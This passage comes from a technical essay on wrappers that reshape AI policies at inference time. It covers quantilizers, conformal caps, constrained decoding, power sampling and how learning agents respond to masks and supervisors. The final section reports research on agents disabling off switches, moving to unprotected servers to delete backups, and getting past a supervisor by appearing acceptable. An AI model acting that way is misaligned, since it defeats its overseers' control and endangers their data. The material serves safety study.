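Best-of-Tails chooses weights between linear and exponential for each prompt by checking how closely the highest scores cluster near the maximum. It moves towards linear weights when many responses score near the maximum, and towards exponential weights, which are better at picking out a rare good response, when few do. It reached higher peak accuracy than linear weighting without the late fall. But its estimate of the clustering is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and the rule that turns the estimate into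 weights is a heuristic. The clustering also doesn't show whether the scores are right, since a reward model can wrongly give high scores to many responses or to just one.

### Calibrating the score against correct answers

A more direct remedy is to check the score on cases where the right answer is known. Khalaf and colleagues did this in 2025 with HedgeTune, which uses a small calibration set to choose how strongly to follow the reward model. They also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and so comes close to the tilted policy when scores are spread evenly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes both methods and extends HedgeTune. SLOP, or "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", raises several models' probabilities and reward models' exponentiated scores to powers and multiplies the results. It fits the powers, which may be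 negative, on calibration questions.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial reward model whose accuracy Wang and colleagues could set. The model alone got 63.4% right when sampled and 66.1% with greedy choice. Following only the reward model gave whatever accuracy the reward model had, even when that was far below the model's own. Calibrated tilting gave the reward model no weight once its accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of guessing. SLOP could also give it a negative weight, because a reward model that does worse than guessing is evidence against the answers it prefers.

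Wang and colleagues pooled the scores of four small language models on grade-school maths questions, and one of the four wrote the candidate answers. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on the other 1,119. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly. The last two columns average over 20 to 200 candidates per question, and the best-of-n column uses whichever score worked best.

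| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 points to best-of-n for the three weaker models, and nothing for the strongest. Phi-3.5-mini also helped score the weaker models' answers, and a single sample from it was more accurate than any of their wrapped results. The method needs questions with known answers, which are easy to find in arithmetic, but a company would struggle to collect 200 examples of the rare harms it most wants its agent to avoid.

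### Why a small KL divergence does not bound harm

Suppose a base policy takes some catastrophic action with probability one in a million. A wrapper raises that probability to 0.01 and multiplies all the others by about 0.99. The action is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only

$$0.01\,\ln(10{,}000) + 0.99\,\ln(0.99) \approx 0.082$$

This is less than the 0.105 for the mask that stopped the disk agent from deleting the backups, because the logarithm turns a factor of 10,000 into 9.2 and the average multiplies that by the action's new probability, which is small. But if the catastrophe causes a loss of a million units, the expected loss rises from 1 unit to 10,000.

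Best-of-8 can have a KL divergence of up to 1.204, almost 15 times as large, but it can raise the same action's probability to at most eight in a million. The wrapped agent can take an action only if it appears among the eight samples, and the chance of that is at most eight times the action's base probability. Best-of-$n$ therefore never has a likelihood ratio above $n$.

If the likelihood ratio is at most $M$, the KL divergence is at most $\ln M$, because KL divergence is an average of the log ratio and an average can't exceed the largest value. A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio, however, because it restricts only the average change. Protecting against rare but very harmful actions therefore requires a limit on the largest ratio.

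### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a decision rule around such a limit in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and samples from that fraction. Every action fully inside the top fraction has its base probability divided by $q$. An action on the boundary gets the probability left over, and lower-scoring actions get zero. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer copies the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action available to the base policy.

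With $q = 0.5$ and space freed as the score, the top half of the disk agent's probability is made up of 0.10 for deleting the backups, 0.30 for deleting old logs and 0.10 of the 0.50 for compressing. Doubling these gives probabilities of 0.20 for deleting the backups, 0.60 for deleting old logs and 0.20 for compressing.

No action's likelihood ratio exceeds $1/q$, because the rule either divides a probability by $q$ or assigns something smaller. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

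$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This holds for every non-negative cost, including costs that nobody has thought of or measured. If a base policy deletes the backups once in 10,000 runs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000, even when that action has the highest score and a rule that maximised the score would take it every time.

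Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with $n$ in place of $1/q$. Taylor's theorem shows that the quantilizer is also optimal in one setting. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus a hidden cost, and we know only that the cost is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the base policy. Then the policy with the best guaranteed value is a quantilizer for some $q$.

In the worst case, an adversary puts all of the hidden cost on the action with the largest likelihood ratio, which makes the wrapped policy's expected cost $k$ times that ratio. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest ratio. Among policies whose ratios don't exceed $1/q$, a quantilizer has the highest expected score because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap permits. With a cap of 8, it gives the disk agent an expected score of 2.80, compared with 2.55 for best-of-8. A policy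 that uses an action outside the base policy's support has no guarantee, because the adversary could give that action an unlimited cost without changing the base policy's average cost.

The best $q$ depends on $k$. If the disk agent's hidden costs average at most 0.2 under the base policy, $q = 0.4$ gives the best guarantee. If losing the backups costs 100 units, the base policy's average cost is 10, and $q = 1$ is best, which leaves the base policy unchanged. Even then the guaranteed value is negative, so the company would do better not to run the agent.

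### Objections and replies

The guarantee is useful only if the base policy gives harmful actions a low probability. With $q = 0.1$, it allows the disk agent's probability of deleting the backups to rise from 0.10 to 1, and the probability does rise to 1. MIRI suggests a base policy that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. But a model trained to imitate people only approximates them. If it gives a terrible action a probability of one in a million where people would give it one in a billion, the quantilizer multiplies the model's higher probability.

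One reply is that the base policy needn't be perfect. An organisation that already runs a system with an acceptable record can use it as the base policy, and the guarantee then limits how much worse the results could get. This is a good answer for harms common enough to appear in the record. For rarer harms, the organisation needs another reason to trust the base policy.

Unusual achievements are a harder problem, since they may need unusual actions. If a base policy produces a working plan for a new drug once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million to choose that plan reliably, and its guarantee then permits a millionfold increase in expected cost. Taylor's paper presents quantilizers as a tool for limited tasks. It also proposes a variant that must have low impact only within a specified domain, which could allow large benefits without a proportional rise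 in cost. The bound describes the worst case, in which the harmful actions are concentrated among those with the highest scores, and expected cost rises by less than the full factor otherwise.

The optimality theorem for quantilizers assumes that nobody knows where the hidden costs lie. If a developer expects them to be concentrated among the highest-scoring actions, a quantilizer is no longer the best rule. Discarding the highest-scoring 10% of the disk agent's probability before sampling would remove the deletion of backups, which the quantilizer favours.

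MIRI also considers the objection that any agent that settles for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base policy would rarely do so. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the permitted increase in an action's probability can compound.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the score can also miss benefits. If the hidden part of an action's value has no upper or lower limit, copying the base policy is the only strategy with a guarantee, because a quantilizer could keep an action with a huge hidden harm and drop another whose huge hidden benefit would have offset it. If the hidden harm has a known maximum but the hidden benefit has none, either copying the base policy or maximising the score gives the best guarantee.

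Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using human demonstrations as the base policy. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they weren't wrappers, but they were meant to approximate the policy such a wrapper would produce. Agents trained to maximise the scores exploited them. One was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over instead of walking, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

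The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in the walking task, where a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did clearly better. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a task where a car has to climb a hill, even though pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The experiments support staying close to human behaviour when a score is flawed, but they give little evidence that selecting the top demonstrations improves on copying all of them.

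### Setting the cap from data

Quantilizers leave open how large a ratio is acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate it from the record of a safe policy. Their method takes a safe policy $\pi_0$, a new policy $\pi_t$ that may perform better but is untested, and the highest average loss that the user will tolerate. It then caps the new policy's probabilities at $M$ times the safe policy's and rescales:

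$$\pi_M(a) \propto \min\left(\pi_t(a),\; M\,\pi_0(a)\right)$$

A low cap gives the safe policy and a high one gives the new policy. Suppose the disk agent is the new policy and the company already has a more cautious one:

| Policy | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| New policy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
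| Capped at M = 1.5 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.180 | 0.020 |

The cap leaves the probabilities of asking and compressing at 0.10 and 0.50, and lowers those of the two deletions to 0.135 and 0.015. The four probabilities now sum to 0.75, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the largest ratio to the safe policy's probabilities from 1.5 to 2. By the quantilizer argument, the expected value of any non-negative cost function is then at most twice its expected value under the safe policy.

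For a language model's responses, the wrapper can use rejection sampling to get the same policy without the rescaling step. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability $M\pi_0(a)/\pi_t(a)$, or always if that value exceeds 1, and draws again after each rejection. At $M = 1.5$, it always accepts asking and compressing, accepts deleting old logs 45% of the time, and accepts deleting the backups 15% of the time. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy instead takes fewer attempts.

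If the company tolerated a 2% chance of deleting the backups, 1.5 would be exactly the right cap. But the company doesn't know the true risks and has only the safe policy's record. The method therefore estimates a cap's risk by averaging the recorded losses, weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the capped policy to its probability under the safe policy. Trying many caps and keeping the highest that looked safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance, so the method adds an imaginary observation with the largest possible loss and weight. It starts from a low cap and raises it until the adjusted average exceeds the tolerance.

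With 200 recorded actions, two of which deleted the backups, the calculation stops at a cap of about 0.69. After rescaling, no action is more than 1.34 times as likely as under the safe policy, and the chance of deleting the backups is 1.3%. The company gives up some performance because it has so few recorded actions.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays below the tolerance plus a slack term. The slack is small if the weights change smoothly with the cap and if replacing one calibration record would hardly change the chosen cap. Both conditions concern the policies and the calibration procedure, so the user doesn't have to know how harm arises in the environment. But the proof requires that the safe policy meets the tolerance, losses have a known maximum and the mix of situations stays the same. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the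 working system uses approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

The guarantee is an average over situations, so a 2% tolerance would permit an agent that always deletes the backups in 2% of situations and is harmless in the rest.

The first of the three experiments tested a related method for setting thresholds, without a capped policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among the remaining claims stayed at or below every target. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

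The second experiment used the cap to control which records a learning system collected from three datasets, with a 20% tolerance for records that broke an artificial constraint. The method stayed within that tolerance while the system's prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the uncontrolled version.

In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated molecule design task. Without a cap, the share of invalid proposals rose to nearly 80%. The cap kept that share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A laboratory might accept a tolerance that high, since an invalid sequence wastes only one attempt. An agent that can delete backups would need a far lower tolerance and a safe policy with a record far longer than 200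 actions.

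## Changing each step compared with changing the whole course of action

A wrapper can transform the probabilities at each step of a response or task, or it can transform the probabilities of complete sequences. Applying the same transform in these two ways usually gives different policies when there are several steps, because a change to one step doesn't account for what comes after it.

### Masking each step

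Suppose a model begins 60% of its outputs with token X and 40% with token Y. Outputs that begin with X have a 10% chance of satisfying a format rule, and outputs that begin with Y always satisfy it. A step-by-step mask forbids a token only if no valid output can continue from it. Both X and Y can lead to valid outputs, so the mask leaves the probability of X at 60%, then restricts the later tokens so that every output beginning with X satisfies the rule.

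Drawing complete outputs until one is valid gives a different result. Valid X outputs have a total base probability of 0.06 and valid Y outputs have 0.40, so the probability of X is 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

The step-by-step mask multiplies the probability of each valid X output by ten and leaves the probabilities of the Y outputs unchanged. Conditioning on the whole output multiplies the probability of every valid output by 2.17, which preserves the ratios between them. *AdapTrack* (2025) makes preserving these ratios the formal goal of constrained decoding. Conditioning also stays closer to the base policy, with a KL divergence of 0.78 compared with 1.38 for the mask. The earlier result that a mask is the smallest change that obeys a rule therefore applies to complete outputs only if the mask acts on complete outputs.

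A wrapper can sample from the conditioned policy one token at a time if it weights each token by its prospects:

$$\pi(a \mid h, \text{valid}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,c(h,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid h)\,c(h,b)}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, and $c(h,a)$ is the probability that the base model would produce a valid output after adding token $a$. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 for X and 1 for Y. A mask in effect rounds every nonzero $c$ up to 1. Sampling with a mask can therefore commit to an opening even when the most probable outputs with that opening are errors, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out.

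In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the language model Mixtral to demonstrate the problem. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. They then used a step-by-step mask to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model often began with 0, after which the mask left 00000 as the only possible output.

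### The cost of correcting the mask

Computing $c$ exactly would require summing over every possible ending, which is infeasible for a language model. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates $c$ from the samples it has already drawn. It begins as an ordinary mask, records how much probability the mask removed along each sampled path, and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly. The estimates converge on the true values, but this can take a long time. On one program-writing problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for the mask. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its samples were correct, compared with 363 for the mask.

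Rejection sampling draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones, so it needs no estimate of $c$. But valid outputs may be very rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only two of 500 samples fitted the grammar.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that reduces the waste. Each time the model writes an output, CARS records all the invalid tokens it could have chosen at each step and excludes them from later samples. The accepted outputs still follow the conditioned policy exactly. On 1,034 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to turn into database queries, CARS got 57.8% right, compared with 52.5% for the mask. Plain rejection sampling got 57.6% right but needed 2.06 samples per question,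 while CARS needed 1.11. The gain in accuracy over the mask therefore seems to come from exact conditioning, and the reduction in samples from excluding the recorded tokens.

CARS works less well when an output can break the rule only near its end, because each failure then rules out very little. In one of the hardest tests, no exact method found 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

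Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a valid output from the mask and revise it. In each round, they cut the output at some point and use the mask to write a new ending. They then use a formula to accept or reject the new output, based on how probable the old and new outputs are under the base model and how likely the mask is to propose each. After ten rounds, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than the mask's, depending on how the method chose the cut. When a bug-finding program started its tests of SQLite from these outputs, it reached up to 33.7% of the code's branches, compared with 28.3% when it started from the mask's outputs. Among the three versions of the method, though, those closer to the conditioned policy reached slightly fewer branches.

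A wrapper can also learn $c$ in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and label every step by whether the finished output was valid. They then fit a small model, SHIM, to predict the label from the candidate token and what the masking software already tracks about its place in the grammar. The figures below are averages over 14 grammars for short programs.

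| Method | KL divergence from exact conditioning | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simplest version with all inputs | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The comparison covers only valid outputs that the model produced in 1,000 unmasked draws. It therefore leaves out any probability a method gives to valid outputs the model would almost never write, whose probability a mask can inflate most. SHIM was also less reliable on database queries. On one of the four tested, the mask stayed closest to exact conditioning.

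*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gets a similar forecast by combining the rule with a simpler statistical model of text, for which the sum over endings can feasibly be computed. Its sampler converged much better, with far fewer candidates, than one based on step-by-step masks.

### Sharpening whole sequences

Lowering the temperature at each step also differs from sharpening the distribution over complete outputs. Suppose a model chooses X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, and X leads to ten equally likely outputs while Y leads to only one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step, giving X a weight of 0.36 and Y a weight of 0.16, so X's probability rises to 0.69 after normalization. Squaring the probabilities of complete outputs instead gives X a total weight of $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$ and Y a weight of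 0.16, so X's probability falls to 0.18.

Sharpening each step adds up the probabilities of the outputs each option leads to, then squares the total, so it favours X, whose ten outputs are likely in total. Sharpening complete outputs squares each output's probability before adding them up, so it favours Y, which leads to the single most likely output.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a tempting first step can lead to many individually unlikely continuations. They raise the probabilities of complete outputs to the fourth power. Their sampler adds 192 tokens at a time, then makes ten attempts to revise the text so far, each time picking a random position and rewriting everything after it. It replaces the current text $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

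$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')^4\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)^4\,g(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $g(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The formula needs only the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, so there is no need to sum over all possible outputs. With enough revisions, the results follow the sharpened distribution.

Karan and Du compared this method with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which they used to train the models on maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

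| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened outputs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

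Training gave better maths results than sharpening for both Qwen models, but sharpening did better on programming, which the training did not cover. The Phi results are a weak basis for comparing the two methods, because training barely improved that model's maths and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone provided more than 60% of the gain from sharpening in every row, with almost no extra computation. On the maths test, sharpening complete outputs required about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

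Later methods are faster than Karan and Du's sampler. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the sampler's repeated revisions with short trial continuations, which makes it up to ten times faster, though it is still 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary decoding. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidates in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest, and takes only slightly longer than ordinary decoding.

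*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the final candidates had only six distinct openings. A simpler method that periodically copied the most probable partial outputs achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, but it beat low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. The gains therefore seem to come from finding outputs that are likely under the base model, with little added by sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution.

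Sharpening can also make a model's outputs too similar. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that this matters for systems that combine several samples, because the samples may share the same mistake.

### Forecasting the score of a finished response

Tilting by the score of a complete response has the same difficulty, because the score arrives only at the end. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, set out the exact step-by-step rule:

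$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\,e^{v(h,a)}, \qquad v(h,a) = \ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{s/\beta} \mid h, a\right]$$

The quantity $v$ is called the soft value. We compute it by letting the base policy finish the response many times after action $a$, averaging the exponentiated final scores, and taking the logarithm.

The masking and sharpening examples follow the same rule. For a mask, the exponentiated score is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, so its average is $c$. For squaring, the exponentiated score is the output's own probability. Its average for X is 0.06, and multiplying by X's base probability of 0.6 gives the weight of 0.036 found above.

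A forecast of each action's average score isn't enough to reproduce exact tilting. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the base policy. The first leads to a score of 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the second always leads to a score of 1. Both average 1, but at strength 1 the exponentiated scores average 4.19 for the first and 2.72 for the second. Exact tilting therefore chooses the first action 61% of the time.

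In controlled decoding methods, a developer runs the base model many times, scores the finished responses, and trains a small network to predict the final score from each partial response. During use, the wrapper multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of the score predicted for it. Özgü and colleagues name FUDGE and NADO as earlier methods that learn similar predictors, and SHIM learns one for grammars.

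Errors in the forecast add up over the steps. If $s/\beta$ always lies between $-B$ and $B$, Madhow and colleagues prove that no outcome's probability can differ from its value under exact tilting by more than

$$\frac{e^{2B}}{2}\sqrt{\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the typical error of the forecast at step $t$, measured on partial responses from the base policy. With $B = 1$ and an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the limit is 0.37. With $B = 2$, it is 2.7, which says nothing about a probability. A guarantee of this kind is therefore useful only for mild tilting or very accurate forecasts.

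### How limits multiply

A wrapper that slightly changes each step can greatly change the whole course of action. The likelihood ratio of a complete run is the product of the ratios at each step. The environment's responses have the same probabilities with and without the wrapper, so they cancel. KL divergence adds up over the steps, and the largest possible ratios at each step multiply.

Suppose the disk agent frees space on ten servers in turn, each with its own copy of the backups. The company loses its data only if the agent deletes all ten copies, which the base policy does with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ at each step raises the chance of each deletion from 0.10 to 0.20, so the chance of losing all ten copies rises to $0.2^{10}$, 1,024 times as high. With $q = 0.1$ at each step, the agent is certain to delete all ten copies.

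A quantilizer that ranked complete ten-step plans with $q = 0.5$ could at most double the probability of that disaster. One that ranked actions separately at each step would need a $q$ of about 0.93 every time to give the same guarantee, which leaves little room to improve on the base policy. Likewise, in best-of-n, choosing the better of two complete responses at most doubles any response's probability, while choosing the better of two candidates at each of ten tokens can multiply it by up to 1,024.

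The changes a mask makes at each step also accumulate. On one program-writing task, Parys and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often gave 2% to 8% of its probability to invalid tokens at each position. If a mask removes 5% of the probability at each of 30 steps, every valid output becomes about 4.7 times as likely. Conditioning on the complete output being valid would raise each one by the same factor, so the mask would not distort their relative probabilities. Masking and conditioning differ only when the mask removes more probability along some paths than others.

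A chatbot can draw several complete responses before sending one, but an agent's first action may change the world before the agent takes its second. Such an agent can compare complete plans only if it has a simulator or a good model of what will happen. Otherwise, a wrapper can keep a running product of the likelihood ratios and return control to the base policy before the product could exceed a set limit, so that the limit applies to the whole run.

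### Unfamiliar situations

A limit on a whole run's likelihood ratio also limits how often the wrapped agent reaches any situation. If no run becomes more than twice as likely, no situation does either. Limits on single steps are much weaker. With $q = 0.5$ at each of ten steps, a situation that the base policy reaches in one run out of 1,024 could occur in every run.

If the developer tested the base policy 10,000 times, only about ten runs would have reached that situation. The model may have had little training there, and an outside score or forecast learned from the base policy's runs would also have few examples of it. The wrapper can therefore lead the agent into situations where both the agent and the wrapper are least reliable.

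Mistakes can build up from step to step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps in familiar situations. Over 100 steps, it averages one wrong step if it always recovers at once, but 37 if its first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is also wrong. Most agents fall between these extremes. A wrapper can cause the first move into an unfamiliar situation even when the base policy has made no mistake.

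Park and colleagues' binary strings are a simple example of this. Once the mask has accepted an initial 0, it must force the model into an ending it would almost never choose. In their illustration, the base model completes 0000 as the required five-digit string with a probability of about one in 200 million.

Unfamiliar situations may also explain two earlier results with agents. Hossain and colleagues' walking robot did far worse when wrapped, and a small change in balance could have put it in positions its controller had rarely had to recover from. In the MACHIAVELLI games, steering in either direction may have led the agents to parts of the story they had rarely reached in training.

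These results don't prove that unfamiliar situations were the cause, since a wrapper can also choose worse actions in familiar ones. A direct test would start the unwrapped policy from situations that the wrapped agent had reached. If the unwrapped policy also did badly there, the situations would be part of the cause.

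## How a model responds when its actions are altered

Whether a model adapts to a wrapper depends on whether it can still learn and what it can read. A policy with fixed weights and no memory can't adapt, but a language model with fixed weights can adapt within a single run because it reads its own altered outputs. A policy that keeps training under a wrapper can change permanently, in ways that depend on the learning algorithm.

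### Policies that no longer learn

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Under this definition, a trained policy with fixed weights usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They compare this to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

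Suppose an agent is trying to free disk space, and a filter added after training discards its command whenever it tries to delete the backups. The disk stays as full as before, so the agent faces the same situation and again has a 0.10 probability of choosing the deletion. In a severe form of this, which control engineers call chattering, a controller keeps pushing towards a limit and a safety filter keeps stopping it, which makes the motion jerky and inefficient. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) gives this as a reason to train controllers with the filter already in place.

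### Learning algorithms that ignore the wrapper, and ones that adapt

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a general model of learning under a wrapper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ directly gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In their modified-action decision process, a separate function $P_A$ determines what happens:

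$$\dot{\pi}(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

The virtual policy $\pi$ corresponds to the base policy, except that it is still changing, and the empirical policy $\dot{\pi}$ corresponds to the wrapped policy. $P_A$ can be a simple mask, but it can also depend on the whole policy, so the formalism covers a supervisor who inspects a network before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that a learning algorithm can have under a wrapper. An algorithm with an adversarial state incentive favours policies that steer towards states where the wrapper restricts them less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. An algorithm with an adversarial policy incentive favours policies shaped so that the wrapper doesn't intervene. This may be harmless, as when an agent stops proposing forbidden actions, or deceptive, as when a policy only looks acceptable to its overseer.

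Which incentives arise depends on what the algorithm optimises. Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The objectives differ in their choice of $a'$:

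- **Bellman optimality**, the basis of the Q-learning algorithm, uses the action with the highest $Q$. $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without the wrapper.
- **Virtual policy value** draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, which also leaves $P_A$ out.
- **Empirical policy value** uses the action that the environment received. It accounts for the wrapper's future interventions but not for its effect on the present action, so it creates only the state incentive.
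- **Reward maximisation** doesn't use the equation. It compares whole policies by the reward they earn with the wrapper in place, which creates both incentives. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep the successful ones, work this way.

Suppose the disk agent can work on either of two servers. Compressing logs earns 2 on the large server and 0.5 on the small one, and deleting the backups earns 3 and 1. On the large server only, a wrapper replaces any deletion of backups with a question to the owner, which earns nothing. If the agent already knows what each action earns when it goes through, the objectives lead to these choices:

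| Objective | Server chosen | Action proposed there | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Large | Delete backups | 0 |
| Virtual policy value | Large | Delete backups | 0 |
| Empirical policy value | Small | Delete backups | 1 |
| Reward maximisation | Large | Compress logs | 2 |

The agents that ignore the wrapper keep proposing a deletion that never happens. The agent that uses the empirical policy value accounts for the intervention and moves to the small server, where the backups are unprotected. Reward maximisation gives the best behaviour here only because of the reward values in this example. If compressing logs on the large server earned less than 1, the reward-maximising agent would also move to the small server and delete its backups.

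Langlois and Everitt found the same split in experiments. In one environment, the agent chose between a real task and a simulated one. The reward in both had a flaw that the agent could exploit. A supervisor checked the policy and aborted the real task if it expected the agent to exploit the flaw. Q-learning and a virtual-value version of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, chose the real task in all 100 training runs and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped them. The empirical-value version of Sarsa chose the unsupervised simulation. The evolution strategy got past the supervisor, much as an agent in earlier work by Saunders and colleagues had got past a learned action filter. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that ignored the supervisor are preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

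An algorithm that ignores a wrapper's changes to its actions will ignore harmful changes too, unless the designer treats those as part of the environment. In two small grid worlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

This work extends Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 study of interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore such interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Leike and colleagues later suggested that the difference was between off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions another policy chose, and on-policy ones, which learn about the policy they are following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores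 the wrapper.

The proof that the wrapper doesn't affect what Q-learning learns assumes that training carries out every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent mask prevents this. If the disk agent's deletions never go through, it never learns what reward they bring, and its estimate of that reward stays at its starting value. The result applies better to occasional interruptions than to permanent prohibitions.

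### Agents that come to depend on a mask

Policy-gradient training directly raises the logits of actions that led to reward. Suppose the disk agent compresses the logs and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update to the logits is proportional to −0.10 for asking, 0.50 for compressing, −0.30 for deleting logs and −0.10 for deleting backups. With a mask on deleting backups, these values become −0.111, 0.444, −0.333 and 0. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the masked update is the correct one for the masked policy. But that update gives the agent no direct signal about the blocked action.

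Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that hid units the agents couldn't command. With the mask, the agents earned 40 points on all four map sizes. When the mask was removed, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they wasted about 150 of at most 200 steps on invalid selections. They still did far better on the three larger maps than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions, which never averaged more than 1 point there. Invalid actions do nothing in this game, but an unmasked disk agent could delete the backups.

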